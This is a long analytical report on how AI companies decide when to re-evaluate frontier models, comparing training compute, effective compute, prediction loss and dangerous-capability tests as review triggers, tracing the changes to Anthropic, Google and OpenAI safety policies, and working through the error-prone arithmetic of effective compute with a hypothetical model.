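# Reliability of effective compute and capability evaluations as review triggers

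## What a review trigger has to measure

A review trigger is a condition that, once met, requires someone to reassess an AI model or the limits placed on it, which are usually interim. AI companies write these triggers into their safety policies, and some legislatures have put them into law. For example, a company might decide that ordinary safeguards are enough for its current model because tests suggest the model would be of little help to someone building a biological weapon. That decision applies to the model as it was when tested. The next model, or the same model after further work, may be better at biology, so the company needs a rule for when to reassess.

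A review trigger can be a date (review every six months) or a measured quantity (review when it passes a set value). The usual candidates are training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model; effective compute, which adjusts that number for better methods; prediction loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text; and the score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could help cause severe harm. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and nine specify when or how often testing should happen.

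### Why not just use the calendar?

A review date requires no measurement, and nobody can dispute that it has arrived. But a fixed interval only makes sense if about the same amount of change happens in each one, and AI progress has not been that regular. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem in written steps before answering), the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A review every six months would have covered about 3 points of progress at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change of pace to April 2024, five months earlier. Both analyses were done in hindsight, so someone choosing a review interval in mid-2024 could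 not have used them.

The pace also differs between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, splits the index by developer and finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. For the year or so in between, if both companies had been reviewed on the same schedule, much more would have changed between reviews at OpenAI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent estimate from the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about a year's progress at the old pace every six months, or between eight and eighteen months' progress across METR's range.

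The advantage of tying a trigger to a measured quantity is that it would speed up and slow down with the thing it tracks. This works only if someone takes the measurement, gets it roughly right and does so in time, none of which is guaranteed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in the rest of their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Outsiders also have less to work with, because the companies hold the best evidence. Anthropic gave the assessors unusually deep access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

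Some policies use both compute and time thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The company measured those improvements by time because it had no metric for them.

### How a model comes to be, and how it changes

Whether a measurement can detect a change in a model depends on the stage of the model's lifecycle at which the change happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes these stages.

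In pretraining, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other content. A training program adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, until the model predicts the material well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant.

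Post-training is everything done to the weights after pretraining. Developers may fine-tune the model on a narrower set of examples, such as radiology images. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring process rewards the good ones. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and code, which makes the rewards easy to produce in bulk. According to the survey, post-training needs less computation than pretraining. Developers typically alternate it with testing until the model does what they want.

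The remaining ways of improving a model don't change its weights. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps. With scaffolding, a model that could only answer questions can search the web, run a program, read the error message and try again. Inference compute is the computation done when someone uses the model. A user can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by running the same problem many times and keeping the best attempt.

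For most of the past decade, models improved mainly through bigger training runs. The survey finds that since January 2025, improvement has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) pointed out early that governments were writing rules on the assumption that scale in pretraining drives capability, just as companies were turning to other methods. It also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", a claim that now looks weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's own figures as showing a huge gain in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Setting a trigger is still difficult because a model can now improve at any stage.

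### Compute, loss and tests

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. It is attractive as a review trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. No other candidate is available so early. Its weakness is that it doesn't measure ability directly, so a compute trigger also needs a way to relate operations to ability.

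Part of the connection runs through prediction loss. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The loss is the average, over text the model did not see in training, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that really came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next piece | everything before it)

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. At one quarter, the loss would be 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale (2 and 4 in these cases). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large dataset. Pachocki therefore proposes loss as a common measure for comparing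 developers and informing shared safety standards.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to the compute, data and model size used in training. In its simplest form, with C for training compute,

loss(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

where E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and b come from fitting the curve to smaller runs. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would leave 89% of the removable error in place (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Gains are steady and expensive. Developers rely on such curves to forecast how a large run will turn out before paying for it. The forecasts work much better for loss than for particular abilities, and a safety policy is concerned with particular abilities: a curve that predicts the loss to two decimal places does not settle whether the model can help someone culture a pathogen.

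Measuring that requires a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and measuring how much access raises their success rate. Simpler tests give the model questions or computer tasks directly.

In either case the score depends on both the model and the set-up around it. Elicitation is the effort to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time. It matters enough that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes two forecasts for each benchmark it covers, one assuming little elicitation and one assuming a lot. If testers do too little elicitation, known as under-elicitation, the score is too low.

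Tests can also overstate capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems are often less useful in practice than their good results before release suggest, because real tasks are messier than test questions. So neither a high score nor a low one proves whether a system is dangerous.

### On time, late, missed, or a false alarm

If a model's safeguards are adequate up to some capability threshold, judging a trigger requires comparing when the model, as people can actually use it, crosses that threshold with when the review ends.

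- **On time:** the trigger fires early enough for reviewers to finish, and for the developer to act on their findings, before the model crosses.
- **Late:** the trigger fires, but the model crosses before the review and any resulting action are complete.
- **Missed:** the model crosses and the trigger never fires.
- **False alarm:** the trigger fires when the model is nowhere near the threshold, and the review has nothing to change.

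An early warning should prompt a review while the model is approaching the threshold but still below it. A review that finds the model below the threshold is therefore not necessarily a false alarm.

A lower trigger value brings fewer late and missed reviews but more false alarms. A false alarm uses up expert time and may delay a release. A miss is worse because it leaves a dangerous model in circulation under safeguards meant for a weaker one, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall it. A miss is also hard to notice, because a trigger that doesn't fire leaves no record to investigate. Developers therefore have reason to set a wide safety margin, the distance between the level that raises the alarm and the threshold. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) hope that more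 precise measurement will reduce the need for large margins.

### One model's year

A hypothetical model, Heron, illustrates how much the choice of quantity matters. Its developer considers ordinary safeguards sufficient as long as Heron completes fewer than 50 of the 100 tasks in a dangerous-capability evaluation. The developer is considering three possible triggers: training compute above 5 × 10^25 operations, prediction loss below 1.75, or a score of 40 on the evaluation. Heron finishes pretraining in March and undergoes fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, in May. It gets a better scaffold in August, and in October users begin running it with ten times the inference compute.

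| Change | Training compute | Prediction loss | Score, original test set-up | Score, newest scaffold and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: pretraining ends | 3.00 × 10^25 | 1.80 | 22 | 22 |
| May: fine-tuning | 3.15 × 10^25 | 1.80 | 34 | 34 |
| August: better scaffold | 3.15 × 10^25 | 1.80 | 34 | 43 |
| October: ten times the inference compute | 3.15 × 10^25 | 1.80 | 34 | 55 |

The count of training compute rises by 5% in May and misses the later changes, since neither involves training. The trigger never fires, although Heron crosses the threshold in October. Counts for real models can also stay low. The forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, including post-training, and worried about what this means for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

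Prediction loss does even worse here, because it stops changing in March. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to the OpenAI proposal, points out that the loss describes the raw pretrained model and does not depend on reinforcement learning. Three OpenAI models are a close real-world parallel to Heron. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, according to a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's reply, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026).

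Of the three, only the capability test can detect all four changes, and only if someone reruns it with the new scaffold and the larger budget. An evaluator who repeated the original set-up in October would get 34, the same as in May. That score would be correct for Heron's weights but badly misleading as a measure of what people could do with Heron.

The outcome then depends on when the developer tests. If it tests only once, before a release in May, the trigger never fires. If it retests with the newest set-up every six months after that release, the next test falls in November, a month after the crossing, and the trigger fires late. If it had counted the six months from March, the test would have come in September with a score of 43, leaving a few weeks to finish a review. If it had retested after every change of scaffold, it would have seen the 43 in August. The compute trigger can also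 raise a false alarm. It would fire for a sister model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, mostly on video, that completes 12 of the 100 tasks, but it does not fire for Heron.

Retesting after every change, which seems the best of these rules, works only if the developer knows about every change. The developer always knows about pretraining because it does the pretraining itself, on its own chips or rented ones. But a customer could have written the August scaffold, and anyone with a large enough budget could have decided to spend ten times as much on each problem in October.

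## Triggers in company safety policies since 2023

In October 2024, safety policies at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all called for new tests once a model's effective compute had grown by a set multiple. By April 2026, none did. All three companies now review models at particular moments, such as before a release, after a post-training run or a few months after the last report. Staff decide case by case whether a model has changed enough to need more than a quick check.

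### Twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases

OpenAI chose the smallest multiple, a doubling of effective compute. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to test its models "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. At a minimum, it would test them whenever effective compute had more than doubled or researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. A dedicated team also had to send OpenAI's leadership and board a monthly report that forecast how the risks might change. OpenAI wanted the forecasts because some safeguards, such as tighter security around a model's weights, take a long time to put in place.

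Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers models built by Google DeepMind, followed in May 2024. Google was "aiming to" evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. For each dangerous level of ability, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, Google would write "early warning evaluations". It would set the pass mark low enough that a model would pass while still a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, short of that level. If Google set the pass mark correctly, a model that failed could improve until the next round of evaluations without becoming dangerous.

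Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. According to the changelog in later versions, version 1 had a three-month testing cycle, a sixfold safety margin and a rule setting the compute for elicitation at 1%. Version 2, from October 2024, introduced the fourfold and six-month conditions mentioned in the first section.

Under version 2, staff began with a preliminary assessment, which asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a full one. There were two ways to qualify:

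- The model did better on automated tests in risky domains, by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would have improved the baseline model.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, including better prompting and scaffolding.

If neither trigger applied, no more testing was necessary, although the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) could order it. If either applied, staff had to do a comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month of the trigger. They had to argue that they had considered every important route to serious harm, and run tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to try to elicit those skills with the resources a realistic attacker would have, and informally forecast how much the scores would rise before the next round of testing.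 If staff could not show that the model was far enough below a capability threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it.

The choice of baseline in this rule can determine whether the trigger fires. Suppose a developer releases a series of models, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. If staff compared each model with its predecessor, a fourfold trigger would never fire. If they compared each model with the last fully assessed one, the ratios would be 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1, and the trigger would fire at the fourth release after that assessment.

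The three multiples are easier to compare as lengths of time. In a footnote about a different threshold, Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew 4.2 times a year between about 2018 and May 2024, and that better algorithms contributed a further 2.8 times a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows nearly twelvefold a year. At that rate it doubles in a little over three months, quadruples in about seven and grows sixfold in about nine. These times are rough because the growth rates are industry averages, a single company's training compute rises in jumps, and the companies defined effective compute slightly differently.

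Still, they suggest that the policies worked differently in practice. Anthropic's two conditions would have been met at about the same time. Google's three-month fine-tuning rule would usually have triggered a review well before its sixfold rule, which would have mattered mainly for sudden jumps, such as a new generation of models.

### Why Anthropic went from three months to six

Anthropic said in its changelog that it lengthened the cycle because the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. The same people run and improve the tests, so each additional round leaves them less time to make the next one more informative. Running a good test twice a year may protect people more than running a test four times a year that is likely to miss a dangerous ability.

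The drawback is that a model can improve for longer without a full review. Anthropic's informal estimate at the time was that post-training improvements were worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year. On that estimate, a model would gain a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six, well short of the fourfold increase that triggered a review under the other condition. But the two conditions covered separate kinds of progress, so a model could have gained almost fourfold from pretraining and then improved for almost six months, for a total gain of nearly sevenfold, without meeting either condition.

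This reasoning depends on the threefold estimate. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it did not trust such estimates enough to build a trigger on them. If post-training improvements had been worth sixteenfold a year instead of threefold, six months of them would have equalled the entire fourfold allowance.

Version 2 also removed several numbers from the testing instructions. It replaced the 1% rule for elicitation with a requirement that staff match the effort they expected from real adversaries. It dropped the sixfold safety margin because Anthropic judged that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say how large the margin should be. The company also stopped specifying its list of tests in advance. It had found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one before use, and that a fixed list could miss new risks or signal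 danger too early.

Version 2 left testing methods much more to judgement but kept fixed numbers for when to test. Version 3 also removed the fourfold number.

### What replaced the multiples

OpenAI changed first. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April of that year, the company must test any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless it already has a report showing that its safeguards deal with the risk. OpenAI's examples include:

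- every frontier model it plans to release;
- agents, including some used only inside the company, that substantially advance the frontier;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it;
- a minor update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

Before deployment, each of these goes through automated tests that OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. OpenAI decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which can ask for a "deep dive", such as an outside evaluation, a laboratory study or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

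This arrangement lets OpenAI test often without assembling a team of biologists for every update, but it also makes the process rely heavily on the automated tests. If a model scores below the level set in advance, the panel may decide that nothing more is needed, so a test that understates the model's ability can end the inquiry before an expert examines the model. OpenAI tries to limit this problem by testing with the best scaffolds available and with versions of the model that rarely refuse. It also treats any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI promises in the policy to reassess the evaluations "as needed" when elicitation improves, but sets no date.

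Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.0, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report. If Anthropic decides that an internal model could pose significant additional risks, the analysis is due within 30 days of that decision.

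Risk Reports differ in task from version 2's assessments, even though the range of three to six months may look like a partial return to the old testing cycle. A Risk Report covers all the relevant models together and weighs their abilities against the safeguards in place, whereas the earlier assessments checked whether a particular model had come too close to a threshold.

Anthropic has revised the timing rules twice since then. In May 2026 it changed the baseline for the separate analyses. It now compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, including in release documents, so it does not have to repeat the work for a successor of similar ability. In July, with version 3.4, it allowed a Risk Report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wants these reports to be more thorough than its release documents and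 did not want staff adding very recent developments at short notice.

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google conducts a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases such as a small trial with trusted testers. For later versions of that model, it runs a "material capability change assessment" when a post-training run ends. This lighter check draws on the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may include a few automated early-warning tests. Google repeats the full assessment if the new version has meaningfully improved and the improvement could undermine Google's earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

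Google has kept a safety margin but has not put a number on it. A model should trigger an "alert threshold" when it might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold. It can also adjust the threshold after an alert if it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. This makes sense when the original threshold was too cautious, but Google decides on the adjustment itself and would also have to delay its own release if the threshold stayed in place.

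| Policy | What triggers a review | Company's stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1, September 2023 | A three-month testing cycle | First version |
| Anthropic, version 2, October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements | The three-month cycle took time from better testing |
| Anthropic, version 3, February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus separate analyses of significantly more capable models | None given in the policy for dropping the fourfold rule |
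| Google, version 1, May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | First version |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | First external release, then a check after each post-training run | None given for dropping the sixfold rule |
| OpenAI, beta, December 2023 | Any non-trivial change, including a doubling of effective compute or a major breakthrough | First version |
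| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Models improve more often, so testing must scale |

### Did effective compute fail?

None of the three companies gives that as its reason in these policies. OpenAI comes closest. In its announcement of the new framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". OpenAI gave this as the reason for automating its tests, though it could also be an argument against waiting for compute to double. OpenAI's list of twelve key changes does not mention the old twofold rule.

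In version 2, Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question, described the concept as fairly new and reserved the right to replace it. Anthropic gave this warning before trying the method, so it is not evidence that the method later failed. The main reason Anthropic gives for version 3 is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, so Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. Neither point explains why Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule, and the changelog refers readers to a separate announcement for the reasons behind the rewrite.

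Google does not mention the sixfold rule in its list of changes for version 3.1. The company published two other versions in February and September 2025, so it may have dropped the rule well before April 2026.

The timing fits the shift towards post-training and inference compute described in the first section. That shift is a plausible explanation for all three changes, but only OpenAI has said anything that directly supports it.

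### The rewrite at OpenAI

OpenAI's current rules may not last much longer. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with new laws (OpenAI, 2026), while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Critical is the higher of the Preparedness Framework's two capability thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model roughly meets it if, without human guidance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack.

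The trigger here was a set of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI reached its conclusion within days of the latest tests and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not yet specified the safeguards such a model would need, and under the framework it was to halt further development until it had. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra and a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as signs of growing risk.

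Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The document still linked to the April 2025 announcement for the definition, which suggests that the new version was not yet out. If so, a model reached the threshold before OpenAI finished the update it had expected to make first.

### Where the current rules differ

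All three companies have replaced their numerical triggers with qualitative ones: "significantly more capable" at Anthropic, "material" increases at Google and a "plausible chance" at OpenAI. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has applied such a phrase correctly, but they could not have checked the old multiples either, because each company would have calculated effective compute itself, using its own tests and internal data. A number would still have made it harder for a company to change its mind about what counts as a large improvement after seeing the result.

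Anthropic and Google still decide whether to review a model based on how far it has advanced since an earlier analysis. OpenAI now largely bases the decision on whether the model could reach a dangerous level of capability. This avoids full reviews of models that have improved a lot but are still far from any threshold. However, it requires a rough estimate of the model's capabilities before detailed testing begins. If the company wrongly estimates that a model is far from a threshold, it may never start the review that would correct the mistake.

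The fixed points for review have also tended to move later in a model's life. Anthropic planned under version 2 to track effective compute during pretraining, and OpenAI's 2023 rule explicitly covered training. The clearest obligations now arise at release, at the end of a post-training run or on a reporting date. The companies can still test earlier, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI also promises to select a checkpoint during development if it forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release.

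These differences could matter after a model's release. Heron, the hypothetical model from the first section, is released in May and gets a better scaffold in August, and extra inference compute takes it across the capability threshold in October.

Under Google's rules, the fine-tuning in May leads to a check, but the August and October changes do not require another because they involve no post-training run. Google would depend on having anticipated these changes, which it tries to do by testing with suitable scaffolding and inference compute from the start. It also monitors models after release.

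Under OpenAI's rules, the August scaffold could require new tests if OpenAI released it as a significant new feature. If a customer wrote it, OpenAI would have to notice the improvement through its general monitoring of elicitation techniques. The same is true of the larger budgets in October.

Anthropic would have to publish another Risk Report even if no one had noticed a change. If the last one came out with the release in May, the next would be due between August and November. A report in August could catch Heron in time if staff reran the tests with the new scaffold, but one in November would be too late. Because a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, one published at the start of November might not cover most of October.

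## How effective compute is calculated

Effective compute converts a measurement of how well a model predicts text into an amount of training compute. Suppose a developer using an older method would have needed 8 × 10^25 operations to predict text as well as a new model does. The new model's effective compute is then 8 × 10^25 operations, however many the developer used to train it. The twofold, fourfold and sixfold multiples in the old policies were ratios between two effective compute figures.

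Under Anthropic's definition, a K-fold increase in effective compute means that a pretrained model has improved on relevant tasks by as much as the baseline model would with K times the training compute. The company planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science, but regarded the method as an open question. Google defined effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute in a single number. Neither definition specifies a baseline, a set of test text or a formula, so two companies could follow either definition and get different results for the same pair of models.

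### From a loss to an amount of compute

The calculation runs a scaling law backwards: the developer knows the loss and wants the compute.

1. The developer chooses a baseline method, uses it to train a series of models with different amounts of compute, and fits a curve to their losses on a fixed set of text.
2. The developer measures the new model's loss on the same text.
3. The developer finds the point where the baseline curve reaches that loss and reads off the compute.
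4. The developer divides this figure by the one for the last reviewed model. The result is K.

The first section gave the curve as loss(C) = E + A × C^(−b), where E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Call the part above the floor the reducible loss, L, so that L = A × C^(−b). Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − b log C. This is why, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes after subtraction of the floor. Solving for compute gives C = (A/L)^(1/b). If L1 is the reducible loss of the last reviewed model and L2 that of the new one, then

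K = (A/L2)^(1/b) ÷ (A/L1)^(1/b) = (L1/L2)^(1/b)

The constant A cancels, so the developer needs only the two losses, the exponent b and the floor E, which it must subtract from both losses.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found curves of this general shape in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. Google's framework links to this work. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known exponent for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text and found that b was about 0.05 when compute was allocated well. They fitted the curve to the total loss, with no floor, so the example below also sets E to zero.

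Suppose the last fully reviewed model was Egret, the predecessor of the hypothetical Heron. Egret used 1.2 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and has a loss of 1.93. Heron used 3 × 10^25 and has a loss of 1.80. With b at 0.05, 1/b is 20, and K = (1.93/1.80)^20 ≈ 4.0. Heron just reaches a fourfold trigger, although it used only 2.5 times as much training compute as Egret. Better methods account for the remaining factor of 1.6.

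### How a 1% error grows

On this curve, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers reducible loss by about 6.7% (1 − 4^(−0.05) ≈ 0.067). OpenAI's doubling lowers it by 3.4%, and Google's sixfold increase by 8.6%. Raising the ratio of losses to the twentieth power magnifies any error in it, so a 1% error shifts K by about 22% (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22). Heron's true value of 4.0 could therefore be calculated as anything from 3.3 to 4.9.

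Errors of this size are plausible. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that retraining the same model from a different random starting point changes the loss by roughly 0.02, about 1% of Heron's loss. Their models were far smaller, so the figure may not apply to Heron. However, errors that inflate both models' reducible losses in the same proportion cancel out.

Scaling laws have a good record as forecasts despite this fragility. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published scaling curves, recounts that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The curve is so flat that a 22% error in compute moves the predicted loss by only 1%. This makes loss easy to predict from compute, but it also means that a small error in loss becomes a large error in the compute inferred from it.

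Anthropic also planned to use effective compute for a decision with even less room for error. If a model needed stronger security than was in place, the company would not train another with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. An error of 22% could make a new model at 0.9x measure as 1.1x, which would stop training unnecessarily, or make one at 1.1x measure as 0.9x, which would let training continue when it should have stopped.

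### The choice of curve

The floor cannot be zero, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly, but its true value is unknown. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits several curves to the same training runs and gets an exponent of 0.048 with a floor of 0.01, but 0.074 with a floor of 1.05. The quality of the fit hardly helps a developer choose, because a curve with no floor explains 99.3% of the variation in loss and the curve with a floor of 1.05 explains 99.7%. If these two curves described Heron's baseline, K would be 4.3 with no floor and 8.6 with a floor of 1.05. Both values would set off a fourfold trigger, but only the second would set off a sixfold one.

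A higher exponent makes K less sensitive to errors in reducible loss, but K can still be very sensitive to errors in total loss. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found an exponent of about 0.154 and a floor of 1.69. At that exponent, a 1% error in reducible loss changes K by only 7%, but the reducible loss is a small part of the total. If a model's total loss is 1.94, only 0.25 of it lies above the floor, so measuring the total 1% too low makes the reducible part 8% too low and raises K by nearly 70%.

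Extrapolation adds to the uncertainty. Developers are unlikely to use 10^25 operations on an outdated method just to complete a baseline curve, so they have to extend the curve well beyond the runs they fitted it to. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ from one regime to another. A curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens, with an exponent of about 0.03, best fits the training runs in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. If developers assume an exponent of 0.05 when the true one is 0.03, they will calculate a real fourfold increase as 2.3-fold, and the trigger will not fire.

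Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail eventually, because two of their equations contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 operations. They thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Heron's pretraining used more than thirty times that many operations. The exponent of 0.05 therefore illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence about the curve for a current model.

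The choice of baseline method also affects K, but only if the methods have different scaling exponents. Switching between methods with the same exponent multiplies every model's effective compute by the same factor, which cancels in K. When the exponents differ, the same fall in loss can count as a fourfold increase in effective compute against a baseline with an exponent of 0.05 and a 5.7-fold increase against one with an exponent of 0.04.

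Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a real case by training small models of two kinds: Transformers, the design behind modern language models, and LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They then considered a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use a further improvement called mixture of experts. The efficiency of the methods in this series appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

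Most changes of method cause less trouble. Gundlach and colleagues removed several improvements made since 2017 from their Transformer and found almost the same exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* likewise finds nearly identical exponents for five optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. A developer that sticks to a fairly recent Transformer baseline should therefore avoid the worst of the problem until a new design changes the exponent again. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute reduces all this to a single dimension but uses it anyway, noting that major AI labs have adopted it for strategic planning.

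### The choice of test text

Loss depends on how a model divides text into pieces. If Heron used a new system that produced fewer, longer pieces, each piece would be harder to predict, so the loss per piece would rise even if Heron were no worse at predicting the text as a whole. A rise of 5% would make K too low by a factor of 2.7. Developers can avoid this error by converting the loss to a unit that does not depend on the division, such as loss per character.

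The content of the text also affects the curve. Gundlach and colleagues got an exponent of 0.093 after subtracting a floor, well below Chinchilla's 0.154, and note that Chinchilla used different data and divided it differently. For general writing, the choice of text may matter less to the overall trend. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web text and tested them on web text, books and Wikipedia, and the losses fell in parallel.

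Contamination, where some of the test text leaks into a model's training data, is a more serious risk because the model may recall the text instead of predicting it. If 5% of the test text has leaked and the new model has memorised it almost perfectly, its average loss falls by about 5% and K rises to 2.8 with no gain in ability. If the leak affected only the last reviewed model, K would be too low and could hide a real improvement.

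*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) dealt with this by testing 19 models only on text written after all of their training data. A developer could do the same, but would have to keep replacing the test text as its models' training data became more recent. Each time, it would also have to retest the last reviewed model and the baseline models, since losses on different texts are not comparable.

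### Improvements after pretraining

Developers can measure pretraining loss during training, and Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a training run can be used to roughly forecast the rest. A trigger that uses an effective compute figure based on this loss could therefore fire before the model is finished.

The same figure does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Heron's pretraining loss does not change after March, so K is still 4.0 when the model crosses the capability threshold in October. Measuring the loss again after fine-tuning would not solve the problem, because fine-tuning rewards good answers rather than accurate prediction of the test text.

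### Can better test text reveal a dangerous skill?

Even within pretraining, a model can improve sharply at one skill while its average loss on general text barely changes. Suppose laboratory virology makes up 2% of the test text. If a new model's loss on that part falls by 20% and nothing else changes, the average loss falls by 0.4% and K is only 1.08.

Anthropic's plan to weight the data towards dangerous domains is sensible. Giving virology more weight makes the improvement easier to see, but virology text would need about a third of the total weight for this 20% fall to set off a fourfold trigger. A developer watching for four or five kinds of danger cannot give each one a third of the weight. It could calculate a separate K for each domain, but this would cause more false alarms.

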